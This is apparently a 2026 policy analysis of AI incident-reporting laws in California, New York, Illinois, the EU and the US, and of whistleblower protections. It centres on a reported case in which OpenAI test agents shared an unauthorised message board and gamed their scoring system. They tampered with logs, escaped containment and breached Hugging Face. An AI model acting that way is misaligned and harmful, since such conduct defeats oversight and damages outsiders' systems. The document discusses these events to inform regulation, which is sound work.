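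*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on August 26, provides evidence on whether the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI's monitoring. Greenblatt's summary describes agents that worked for days on ways to trick the test's scoring system into accepting cheats, and that tried to tamper with logs. Developers rely on logs to see what their agents have done, so it is now much harder to argue that the models did not use such techniques.

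The deception must also have occurred outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This exemption makes sense, because a company that deliberately tests whether a model will deceive it shouldn't have to file a report each time the model does. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, it had not planned for an attack on a real company, so they considered this requirement arguably met. KQED read the exemption too broadly when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. It also described the law as covering only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, which leaves out the deception category.

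Arnold and Llerena thought the last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, would be the hardest to satisfy. Hacking ability raises the potential for harm, but so do most improvements in AI, and a break-in with limited losses falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

There is a reasonable argument on the other side, because the law's list of catastrophic conduct includes both a cyberattack without human oversight and an escape from the developer's control, and the breach involved both. Cotra, one of the investigators, called it "a major warning shot" in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence. But the model's behaviour must also demonstrate a material increase in risk, and the law doesn't specify how large an increase is material, so a careful lawyer could defend either answer.

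California officials said the hack did not have to be reported. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The office also told the site that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Snow spoke 16 days before the investigators published their evidence about the logs. Cal OES's view may not be final, because Attorney General Rob Bonta, who alone can sue for a penalty under SB 53, has announced an investigation into the hack.

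If OpenAI discovered a critical safety incident by July 21, its report was due by August 5. Under the 72-hour rule that New York and Illinois will apply, it would have been due by July 24. But a developer may know within hours that its model has attacked someone and need weeks to establish that the model deceived it. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are meant to produce this kind of information, so a law should not require a company to have it before the duty to report begins.

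The company also first decides whether an incident qualifies, and officials usually have no way to review a decision not to report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A lack of reports to Cal OES could mean that no critical incidents have happened, or that companies have read the definition narrowly.

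### What a bare report would have left out

Even if the law had clearly applied, OpenAI could have complied by submitting a few sentences saying that models in internal use had escaped a test and entered another company's systems. Its public post of July 21 contained more than that. Arnold and Llerena list questions that such a report would leave open, some first raised by the AI researcher Stephen Casper. By early September, other sources had answered several of these questions, some only partly.

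| Question | What was public by early September 2026 |
|---|---|
| How hard was it to escape the test environment? | The models used a previously unknown software flaw |
| How did the models differ from those that customers use? | The main one was an internal research model, and all ran with reduced safeguards |
| Did the agents try to hide their actions? | They tried to fool the scoring system and tamper with logs |
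| Were there earlier warning signs? | OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, but the investigators could not examine that period |
| How quickly and how well did the company respond? | The investigators agreed not to assess this |
| How will the company prevent another breach? | OpenAI published a plan for stronger isolation, more monitoring and changes to training |

Most of what is known about the agents' behaviour comes from the outside investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. They found that between July 7 and 13 about 1,200 agents, each meant to work in isolation, shared an unauthorised message board. Within four hours the agents developed a way to cheat that worked across the whole test. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, Mission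 Local reported.

None of these details would have appeared in a "short and plain statement", but they change how an official should understand the event. A single model escaping a badly built test environment suggests a problem with the environment. A better environment would only partly fix the problem when hundreds of agents cooperate for days and try to falsify the record. Officials would also want to know whether agents elsewhere in the company were behaving the same way.

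Under limits set by OpenAI, the investigators could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. They also agreed not to look into how effective the company's safeguards were, how far the security failures extended, or how well it investigated and fixed them. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI made no redactions important to their conclusions other than those they noted. The findings about the agents are therefore credible, but they are a poor basis for judging the company.

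OpenAI's technical report concludes that the guardrails it uses for public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. The investigators had agreed not to examine safeguards, so their report cannot confirm this. METR has since called for independent investigations of the root causes of such behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search training data to find out how often similar incidents occurred during training.

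Fortune noted that by July 29 Hugging Face had released a 23-page report, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its original post. OpenAI was still conducting an internal review, a fair reason to wait. But a state that relied on voluntary publication would have learned more in those two weeks from Hugging Face, the victim, than from OpenAI, which trained the models.

### Lowering the threshold for a report

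Arnold and Llerena would require a report on any event likely to change the government's understanding of the risks. These events would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Theft of a model or loss of control over it would count even if nobody was hurt. Deception alone would trigger a report, but an event would no longer have to involve deception to be reportable.

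OpenAI has proposed something narrower. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, it would define these as conduct that could bypass an outsider's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Applied to four kinds of event, the definitions would probably work out as follows:

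| Event | Current state laws | OpenAI's proposal | Arnold and Llerena's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face breach | Uncertain | Report | Report |
| The breach of the Australian health portal | Probably no report | Report | Report |
| Agents falsify logs but never leave the company's network | Report only if this shows greater catastrophic risk | No report | Report |
| Someone steals a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No report | No report | Report |

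OpenAI's wording is clear and easy to apply, which matters a lot when a company has 72 hours to decide. But it only covers incidents that threaten an outsider. Agents that cooperate to deceive their developer are a warning even if they never reach the internet, and a government would much rather hear about them before they do. The federal guidance of October 2026 asks for reports of such internal incidents, but companies can ignore it.

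Some people suspected OpenAI's motives. A journalist quoted in The Next Web said the company gets to advertise how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. According to the same article, OpenAI did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who has often criticised the company, still welcomed the request. He wrote that policymakers find it novel that a model can be dangerous before release, and that it helps to hear this from OpenAI.

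Whether an incident must be reported also depends on how the law treats testing. The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, would require reports when a model hides its actions from monitoring or escapes control. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, it excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Its sponsors cited the Hugging Face breach as evidence of the danger, yet the bill would probably have exempted the breach because it began in a structured test. SB 53's exemption is better because it applies only when the test was designed to look for the behaviour that occurred.

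The main danger of a lower threshold is too many reports. METR found that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, as Arnold and Llerena mention. If every attempt required a report, a state office would receive thousands and could easily overlook a serious one. A sensible rule would require companies to report promptly when a model gets past its containment, reaches an outsider's systems or interferes with monitoring, and would let them report only totals for other incidents. Regulators could stop requiring reports on a category of incident once they understood it well.

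### Cost, timing and the incentive to look less hard

Filing a few basic facts requires almost no effort from a company, but answering all of Arnold and Llerena's questions during an incident would take engineers away from containing it. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice at first, with a fuller report once the company has dealt with the incident or when officials ask for one.

The breach supports that sequence. Hugging Face published its first notice on July 16 and a detailed reconstruction on July 27. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how the company later corrected the duration of the attack, its description of the datasets and the role of other companies. A law that demanded a full account within 72 hours would have produced a report with several mistakes. The current laws fall short because they require a quick notice but not a corrected version.

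For unreleased models, Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports. METR has argued that a regular schedule saves companies work and removes the temptation to rush an assessment just before a launch. The internal-use summaries already follow a regular schedule, so a legislature would mainly need to specify their contents. It could require companies to list the most capable models in internal use, the safeguards on them and the incidents since the last report. Periodic reports are a poor way to learn of an emergency, so incident reports would still be needed.

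Kolt and colleagues worry that companies may test less if they have to report the results. The same concern applies to incidents, because every deadline in the state laws starts when the developer discovers an incident or has reason to believe one has occurred. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents and so have more to report than a careless company, which can truthfully say that it knows of none.

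Legal protection for honest reports would help, as would letting companies submit some information in anonymous or combined form, as Arnold and Llerena suggest. But it would be more direct to require a minimum amount of testing and monitoring. Arnold and Llerena want minimum standards for risk assessments, so that a company cannot shorten its report by testing less. Similarly, OpenAI's proposed duty to monitor models during training and evaluation would prevent a company from reporting fewer incidents by monitoring less. If a company then missed something that adequate monitoring would have caught, the failure to monitor would itself be a violation.

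### Powers to ask for more

Arnold and Llerena want agencies to be able to adjust the rules because a legislature cannot foresee every kind of incident. New York's office will have that power. It may consider additional reporting requirements, including requirements for information after a critical safety incident, and could use this to demand the follow-up reports that the statute leaves optional. It probably could not change the definition of an incident, because the statute sets it.

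California's legislature would have to amend SB 53 to change its definition of a critical safety incident. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but the yearly review it requires from the state's Department of Technology covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

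None of the three laws expressly lets the agency that receives a report demand logs or interview staff. The outside investigators had to accept OpenAI's limits because they were there by invitation. An agency with investigative powers could have asked about the irregular activity OpenAI first detected in May and how the company responded. It would also need people who could understand the answers, and Arnold and Llerena expect states to rely partly on outside auditors.

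Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor will have access to unredacted documents and will check whether the company follows its framework and sends its internal-use summaries. The audit does not directly cover the separate duty to report incidents, though the framework must explain how the company identifies and responds to them. California State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047, an earlier bill of his that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face incident. SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits.

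Companies will reasonably want their answers kept confidential if officials can ask for this much. All three states already exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws. But outside experts then cannot examine what the state receives. In July, researchers discussing the breach in public, including employees of OpenAI and its competitors, raised many of the most useful questions about it.

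Starting on January 1, 2027, California must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, in anonymised and combined form. If Hugging Face had not disclosed the breach and OpenAI had reported it only to the state, the public might first have seen it as part of a total in that report.

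## Reporting duties in the European Union and China

The European Commission can require far more of frontier developers than the three American state laws do. It can demand internal documents from any company that supplies a frontier model in the European Union, examine the model, and fine the company for refusing or giving false answers. These powers took effect on August 2, 2026, twelve days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The Commission soon used them to ask about such incidents.

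### What companies must send

The *EU AI Act* (2024) covers companies, wherever they are based, that supply customers in the EU with "general-purpose AI models", which can do many different tasks. Its strictest duties apply to models "with systemic risk", roughly those that match or exceed the most advanced models available. The law presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

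| Information | What triggers it | When the Commission gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Notification of a large model | The company knows that the model has passed or will pass 10^25 operations | Within two weeks |
| Technical documentation on training, testing and results | A request from the EU AI Office | By the date set in the request |
| Serious-incident report | An incident that causes one of the harms listed in the Act | "Without undue delay" |
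| Model Report, from companies that signed the Code of Practice | Supplying the model in the EU | When the model reaches the market |

Companies have had these duties since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. For models already on the market by that date, companies have until August 2027 to comply. This exception matters little for the frontier because companies replace their best models quickly.

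### Notice of a training run

The two-week limit would achieve little if it ran only from the moment a model crossed the threshold of 10^25 operations. A computing cluster that performs 10^20 operations a second, the size at which President Biden's order required owners to report, would reach that threshold in about 28 hours at full theoretical speed. In 14 days, it could train a model using 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A notice sent two weeks after that model crossed the threshold would arrive after training had ended.

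The law avoids this by starting the notification period as soon as the company knows that the model will cross the threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that companies should estimate the total before a large run begins, since they set aside computing power in advance. If the estimate is above 10^25, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will enforce the Act according to this interpretation.

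In the notice, the company should give the amount of computing to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 operations, and explain how it arrived at the number. An official who reads the notice learns that a large model is coming but not what the model may be able to do.

The Commission will get forecasts of capability mainly from companies that dispute the classification. A company that argues its model is less advanced than its size suggests should supply actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also strongly advises it to add details such as the model's architecture, number of parameters and training techniques. Planned safeguards don't count, because the Commission regards a model with safeguards as still posing the risk. A company at the frontier has little hope of winning such a dispute, so the Commission will tend to receive these forecasts for the least important models.

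The Commission's guidelines treat everything a company develops from one large pretraining run as the same model, so later training counts towards the model's total training compute. The company must keep its documentation up to date and keep assessing the risks. But it does not have to notify the Commission again when further training makes a model much better at hacking, so the Commission has to ask for the updated documents to find out.

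An efficient newcomer might never reach 10^25 operations. The European Commission can still designate the newcomer's model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, which it says include test results, the number of users and access to tools. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. However, someone has to notice the model first, which is easier once the public can use it.

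Companies based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it before they supply a model there. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists and keeps a copy for ten years. If it has reason to think the company is breaking the law, it must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why. A representative paid by the company may be slow to do this, but the duty gives the EU a potential source of information that none of the American laws provides.

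### Serious incidents

A company must report a serious incident in a model with systemic risk to the AI Office, along with any measures that might correct it. The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
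- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU definition is broader in some respects than the American definition of a critical safety incident. An incident can count without proof that the model deceived its developer or that catastrophic risk has increased, and a breach of fundamental rights can count even if nobody is injured. For example, a company might have to report that its agent exposed personal data, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.

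The European definition is narrower in one important respect, however, because it requires harm, whereas the American laws also cover some deception before anyone is hurt. On the Act's wording alone, a company would not have to report hundreds of agents that falsified their logs but never left its network. Whether the Act would require a report on the breach of Hugging Face depends on how much damage the agents did and what data they reached.

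The Act sets no deadline in days for these reports. For "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category covering particular uses of AI, it allows at most 15 days after the company becomes aware of the incident. The Commission has published a reporting template for general-purpose models, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should make companies somewhat more willing to report, although the Commission can still ask for more information about what they report.

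### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act sets out duties in general terms, and the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories send the AI Office a safety and security framework, which covers the company's general approach to risk, and a Model Report on a particular model, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Companies submit both through a dedicated secure platform, which is an improvement on the 2024 US plan to receive notices by email.

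Kwon and Casper describe the Model Report as detailed, but it is due only when a model reaches the market. For systems used internally, the main document is the framework, which contains much less detail about any one model. A signatory must reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, but the signatory decides which changes are material. Incident reporting, however, applies throughout a model's life.

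OpenAI, for example, launched GPT-6 Astra almost four weeks after finding evidence that the model had "critical" hacking ability. If OpenAI supplied the model in the EU from the first day, the Commission should have received a notice about its size before or during training, and a Model Report at about the time of the launch. That schedule did not require OpenAI to report the evidence when it found it. An official could have demanded the evidence, but would have needed some other reason to suspect that it existed.

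OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code. Meta refused, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties, but it must show the Commission that it meets them by other adequate means and submit a report on how it intends to comply. The Commission must then judge a method the company designed for itself, which takes more work and makes the results harder to compare with those of other developers.

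Signing the Code can also help a company that later breaks the rules, because the Commission must consider commitments made under it when setting a fine. This incentive seems sensible as long as companies keep those commitments. A signatory that promised careful risk assessment but didn't do it would have a weak claim to leniency.

### Powers to demand documents and test models

The Commission has the same powers to investigate a company whether or not it signed the Code. Under *Article 91* of the Act, the Commission can request the documentation that companies must keep and any other information it needs to assess whether they comply. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to make such a request on its behalf.

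Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself when the company's answers are insufficient or when it wants to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission may demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including access to source code, and may appoint outside experts to do the testing. Before demanding access, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards.

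CAISI and UK AISI see only what a company agrees to show them, whereas the Commission can require access to any model the Act covers. However, the AI Office must first consult a board of member-state representatives, and the request must give the company time to comply. Its evaluations are therefore better suited to checking a company's claims than to giving early warning.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For a company with €20 billion, the limit is €600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request. It can also fine a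 company for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, intentionally or through negligence.

That last power most affects the quality of what officials learn. A company can legally omit an embarrassing result from a blog post, but omitting it from an answer to the Commission is risky if a later evaluation, a leak or a former employee could reveal it. The power is less effective when the only evidence is in the company's own records and nobody outside knows what to look for.

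### The inquiries of autumn 2026

The European Commission began receiving information about the summer's incidents before it could compel companies to provide it. On July 31, the day after Anthropic described three break-ins by its models, Commission officials told reporters that Anthropic and OpenAI had informed the Commission of their incidents before disclosing them publicly. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes one official who expected the companies to send more information. Enforcement was due to begin on August 2, which gave the companies a good reason to cooperate.

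Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission then sent information requests to a much larger group of more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, and called this the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. Asking many companies at once is useful after a series of incidents, because a regulator that questions only the companies that admitted to incidents will learn nothing about those that stayed silent, and may discourage others from admitting to theirs.

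In October the inquiry narrowed to OpenAI and Anthropic again. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for digital technology, convened the scientific panel on October 9 and cited cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations had lost control of AI agents. On the panel's advice, the AI Office asked the two companies about safety, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. It also asked whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU.

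On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent information requests and was assessing the replies. The "investigation" in earlier headlines was therefore less formal than the planned proceedings.

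The timing of the incidents may give the companies a defence. The duties already applied when the July break-ins happened, but the Commission could not yet enforce them, and lawyers will probably argue over whether it can fine a company for what happened then. That doubt does not extend to the replies the companies sent in the autumn, so a company that misled the Commission in those replies could be fined whatever the outcome on the July events.

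### Whether the law covers escaped test models

The larger dispute is over Article 2(8) of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development on AI models before a company puts them on the market or into service. Some lawyers conclude that the law does not cover a model still in testing, whatever the model does. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

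The text gives the Commission several arguments:

- **Risks from development.** The Act requires companies to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. That duty would mean little if the exemption covered everything before release. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.
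- **Testing in the real world.** The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". This fits Anthropic's use of Claude Haiku 4.5 on live webpages better than it fits OpenAI's hacking test, because OpenAI had meant to keep its models in a closed environment. The Act defines such testing as deliberate trials of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an accidental escape.
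- **Models already on sale.** The exemption ends when a model reaches the market. Arnold and Llerena note that the agents in the Hugging Face breach ran on two models, one of which was GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was releasing Sol to the public that same month, so part of the case may depend on the day it became available in Europe.

The main model in the breach was an internal one, which makes the Commission's position more difficult. But the guidelines treat everything developed from one pretraining run as a single model, so the internal model could count as already on the market if it came from the same run as a product that OpenAI sold in the EU. One of the most useful questions the Commission could ask is therefore which pretraining run the internal model came from.

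A separate exemption, in Article 2(6), covers models developed and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper regard it as narrow. A company that uses an internal model to build commercial products would struggle to show that research was its only purpose, even if it calls the system a research model.

The Commission's reading is reasonable, since an escaped agent can harm people just as much if its developer was still testing it. But even if the courts accept it, regulators would get little early warning, because the law would apply to a test only after containment had failed and the damage had reached the European market. A company whose models nearly escaped, or escaped and harmed only Americans, could still argue that the Commission had no right to ask about the incident.

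The EU did not clarify this when it amended the Act on July 8, 2026, by which time OpenAI's agents were already exchanging messages about how to cheat. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that both research exemptions and the definition of a serious incident stayed the same.

### Chinese developers

China registers generative AI services and has a system for reporting incidents to the regulator. A Chinese company that supplies a model in the EU must give the European Commission the same information as an American company, including notice if training uses more than 10^25 operations.

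Many leading Chinese models are open-source, and the American review under Executive Order 14409 reportedly exempts open-source models. The EU exempts them only from some documentation duties, and it does not exempt those that pose systemic risk. Under the written rules, the EU therefore has a better claim than the United States to information about the strongest Chinese models. A developer would have to test any model covered by the EU's strictest rules and document the results, even if it published no safety evaluation.

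Enforcing this would be difficult. The Commission can fine a company or restrict its access to the European market, but a developer that earns little in Europe has little to lose. If a Chinese company publishes little about its models and incidents, the Commission also has less information to check its answers against.

### What Brussels can learn that Washington cannot

| | European Commission | US federal government |
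|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Companies must give notice | No standing duty since January 2025 |
| Training and test records | Can demand them to check compliance with the Act | Can demand them for certain purposes, such as consumer protection or national defence |
| Access to a model for testing | Can demand it, including source code | Depends on the company's agreement |
| Incidents | Companies must report serious ones | Voluntary guidance, plus political pressure |
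| Models used only inside an American company | Doubtful | Congress could subpoena records, and the Commerce Department could survey companies |

The greatest difference is that the Commission can compel access to the model, while CAISI cannot. The Commission also doesn't need to connect its questions to consumer fraud or weapons production, because assessing the risks of advanced AI is one of the Act's purposes.

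The US government has other advantages, including classified information to test a model against and export controls that can take a product off the market. The EU's AI Act leaves national security to the member states and does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an American company builds a version of its model solely for the Pentagon, the EU has no right to information about it.

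The most serious gap concerns models that stay inside an American company. Kwon and Casper find that the Act can cover internal use, because a company puts an AI system "into service" when it supplies the system for its own use. But the definition refers to use "in the Union", so a system that staff use only in California appears to fall outside it. The same system might be covered if colleagues in a European office began to use it. Whether officials may ask about a dangerous model could therefore depend on where the company's staff use it.

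The European Commission has shown interest in models before their launch. Tech Jacks Solutions' *EU Commission Opens Formal AI Act Inquiry Into Anthropic's Unreleased Mythos Model*, which relays a report by Courthouse News, describes talks with Anthropic about the model's systemic risks. Such talks depend more on goodwill than on law if the company has no plans to sell the model in Europe.

A company can also limit what the Commission may demand by releasing a model elsewhere first. The White House has asked that American testers see new models before British ones. If it extended that request to the EU, the request would not legally protect a company from fines under the Act for a model already on sale there. But the company could comply with the request for a new model by postponing its European release, and the Commission would have to wait for the Model Report.

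## Employees who report to the authorities

The channels described so far depend on what a company publishes, submits or hands over on request. A whistleblower, an employee or contractor who reports wrongdoing or danger to an authority or the public, can tell officials what the company left out and which records to demand. California and the European Union protect some whistleblowers. The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI companies.

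### What an insider can add

Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI about the breach on August 10, but its August 31 reply left out the warnings. The New York Times reported them about four weeks later. Casar and 19 other House Democrats raised the omission in an October 29 letter, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

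Representative Casar's office (2026) had already called OpenAI's reply insufficient in early September, partly because the company had not released the logs he asked for. He could not have complained that warnings were missing, because he had never heard of them.

Employees can also contradict a company's account of its testing. Two Democrats in Congress, Warren and Trahan, reminded OpenAI in a letter that Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022, before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Microsoft at first denied this, then changed its account after a former OpenAI employee spoke up. Only people who were there can say how much time testers had, since a system card lists just the tests and their results. In 2024, employees warned that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of GPT-4o to meet a May release date. Press Herald (2024) quoted a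 spokesperson as saying, "We didn't cut corners on our safety process," though the company acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

Employees sometimes know about models before they are built. In the summer of 2026, staff at AI companies discussed efforts to build models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer of the steps, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal report. Testers monitor AI agents partly by reading this written reasoning, so a government would want to know about such a plan before a company trained the model. None of the American state laws requires a company to disclose such a plan.

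An employee can also reveal who disagreed with the company's decisions. A risk report gives the company's conclusion, and state law leaves the company to decide whether an event counts as a critical safety incident. If the engineers who investigated an event thought it qualified and a manager overruled them, a regulator will probably find out only if one of the engineers reports it.

### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

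When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he had to choose between signing a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and risking almost $2 million in shares he had already earned. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), he refused to sign, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Such a promise goes further than an ordinary confidentiality agreement because it stops a former employee from criticising the company even with publicly known facts.

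In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because they protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks the employees feared came from conduct that was still legal. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns internally and in public without fear of retaliation, according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024).

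The following month, OpenAI whistleblowers disclosed that they had filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), alleging that the company's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. Since the 2008 financial crisis, the SEC has had rules against agreements that stop people from reporting to it, so the complainants could challenge OpenAI's agreements without having to prove that any model was dangerous.

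According to Whistleblower Network News, the complaint and the warnings about GPT-4o led five senators to question OpenAI. In their letter, which Senator Schatz's office published, they pointed out that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict rules against retaliation and channels for whistleblowers, and asked whether OpenAI followed the same practices itself.

### One report under California law

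Suppose an engineer at a large frontier developer in California discovers that colleagues are running an unreleased model without the monitoring that the company's published safety framework promises. SB 53 added whistleblower rules to the California Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces. Her report could proceed like this:

1. **She complains internally.** Large developers must give safety staff an anonymous channel for such reports, and other employees can most likely use it too. The company has to update her every month on its investigation. It must also show the reports to its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any officer or director she accuses.
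2. **She chooses an outside recipient.** She can go to the state Attorney General, who runs a whistleblower hotline, or to a federal authority. The law does not make her complain internally first.
3. **The company fires her, and she sues.** She has to show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons.
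4. **She asks for her job back in the meantime.** A judge can grant temporary relief and must consider how her treatment might frighten her colleagues. An appeal does not suspend the order.
5. **The Attorney General checks the report.** The office can sue the company for up to $1 million for breaking its own framework.

An employee's report helps officials most when they seek evidence from the company, which is also the step on which the law offers least guidance. The employee can tell them which logs to request and from which team, but someone in the California Attorney General's office has to be able to interpret those logs. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, concludes that the office will need access to specialised expertise.

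Under California law, the Attorney General may pass an employee's report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, after weighing risks to trade secrets and security. The report is exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office must also publish anonymised, combined figures each year on the reports it has reviewed.

Under SB 53, the state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, compared with $1 million for failing to report an incident. LawAI expects employee lawsuits to be a stronger deterrent than the fine. It also points out that an employee needs only good faith to use the internal reporting channel, but is protected from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause" for her belief. Someone who reports an honest hunch could therefore use the channel as intended and have no claim under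 SB 53 if the company identified and fired her.

### Dangers that break no law

The engineer has strong protection because a company that violates its safety framework also violates SB 53, and California protects any employee who reports a violation of law to a government agency. Her position would be different if the company had fully followed an accurate framework and its unreleased model could still help a novice make a pathogen, because the company would have done nothing illegal.

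SB 53 protects a "covered employee" who reports a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, whether or not anyone has broken the law. The definition on FindLaw limits covered employees to those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks this probably includes most people whose work relates to safety. A court could read it more narrowly, to cover only the team that handles catastrophic risks, or more broadly, to include anyone who works on information security, so an engineer on the training team couldn't be sure of being covered.

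The employee would also have to estimate whether the harm could pass the law's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage. LawAI observes that neither a danger of 49 deaths nor a huge cyberattack that a person had directed the model to carry out would qualify. She needs only reasonable cause for her belief, but nobody can calculate such numbers for a new technology with much confidence. New York's general whistleblower law, by comparison, covers a danger of significant harm to even one person.

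SB 53 does not protect contractors. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists the removal of protections for them among lawmakers' changes to the bill. The omission is serious because frontier developers often hire outsiders to attack their models and run safety tests, and those people are the first to see failures.

The federal Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects people who disclose a substantial and specific danger to the public, but only if they work for the federal government. It could protect a CAISI employee who warned about a dangerous model, but not an engineer at the company that built it.

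On May 15, 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced a bipartisan bill to close that gap. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would protect people who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that could let someone steal AI technology, or a danger to public safety, public health or national security. According to LegisLetter's summary of the bill, *S. 1792*, they could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, and a worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double the lost pay. In *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the senator's office presented the bill as a response to restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements.

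The bill has not left the Senate's health, education and labor committee, although 22 groups wrote to the chairman in support, according to Senator Grassley's office. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed almost identical rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported that the bill was still pending in early November.

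| | Who has protection | What they can report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, general rule | Any employee | A suspected violation of law, including SB 53 | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk, even if legal | In force since January 2026 |
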